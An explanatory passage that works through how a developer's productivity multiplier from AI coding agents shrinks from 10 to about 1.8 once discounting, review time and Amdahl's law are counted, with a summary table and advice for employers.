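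If a colleague spends an hour checking the agents' code, the 28 hours of useful work take nine hours of people's time, and the multiplier drops to 3.1. The tenfold speedup is also the developer's own estimate. If the agents were only five times as fast, they produced 20 hours of work, worth 12 after the same discount. The total would then be 16 hours, and the multiplier would be 2 before counting the colleague's hour.

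All of this assumes that more code is useful even if the developer has no more time for planning or customers. If the other half of the job must grow in step with coding, Amdahl's law gives a multiplier of only 1.8, even if the agents are ten times as fast and none of their work is wasted. The developer would then spend about 45 minutes a day with the agents and the rest of the day on other work.

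| What the figure includes | Useful work, in hours by hand | People's time | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent tasks only | 40 | 4 hours | 10 |
| The whole day | 44 | 8 hours | 5.5 |
| The whole day, with low-value work discounted | 28 | 8 hours | 3.5 |
| The same, with a colleague's review | 28 | 9 hours | 3.1 |
| Both halves of the job growing together | 14.5 | 8 hours | 1.8 |

The developer could honestly defend any of these numbers with the right definition. An employer deciding whether to hire a second developer should first find out whether the firm is short of code or of the other work, and then use one of the lower numbers. If the firm is short of customers, even a real tenfold speedup in coding will be a poor guide to next year's revenue.
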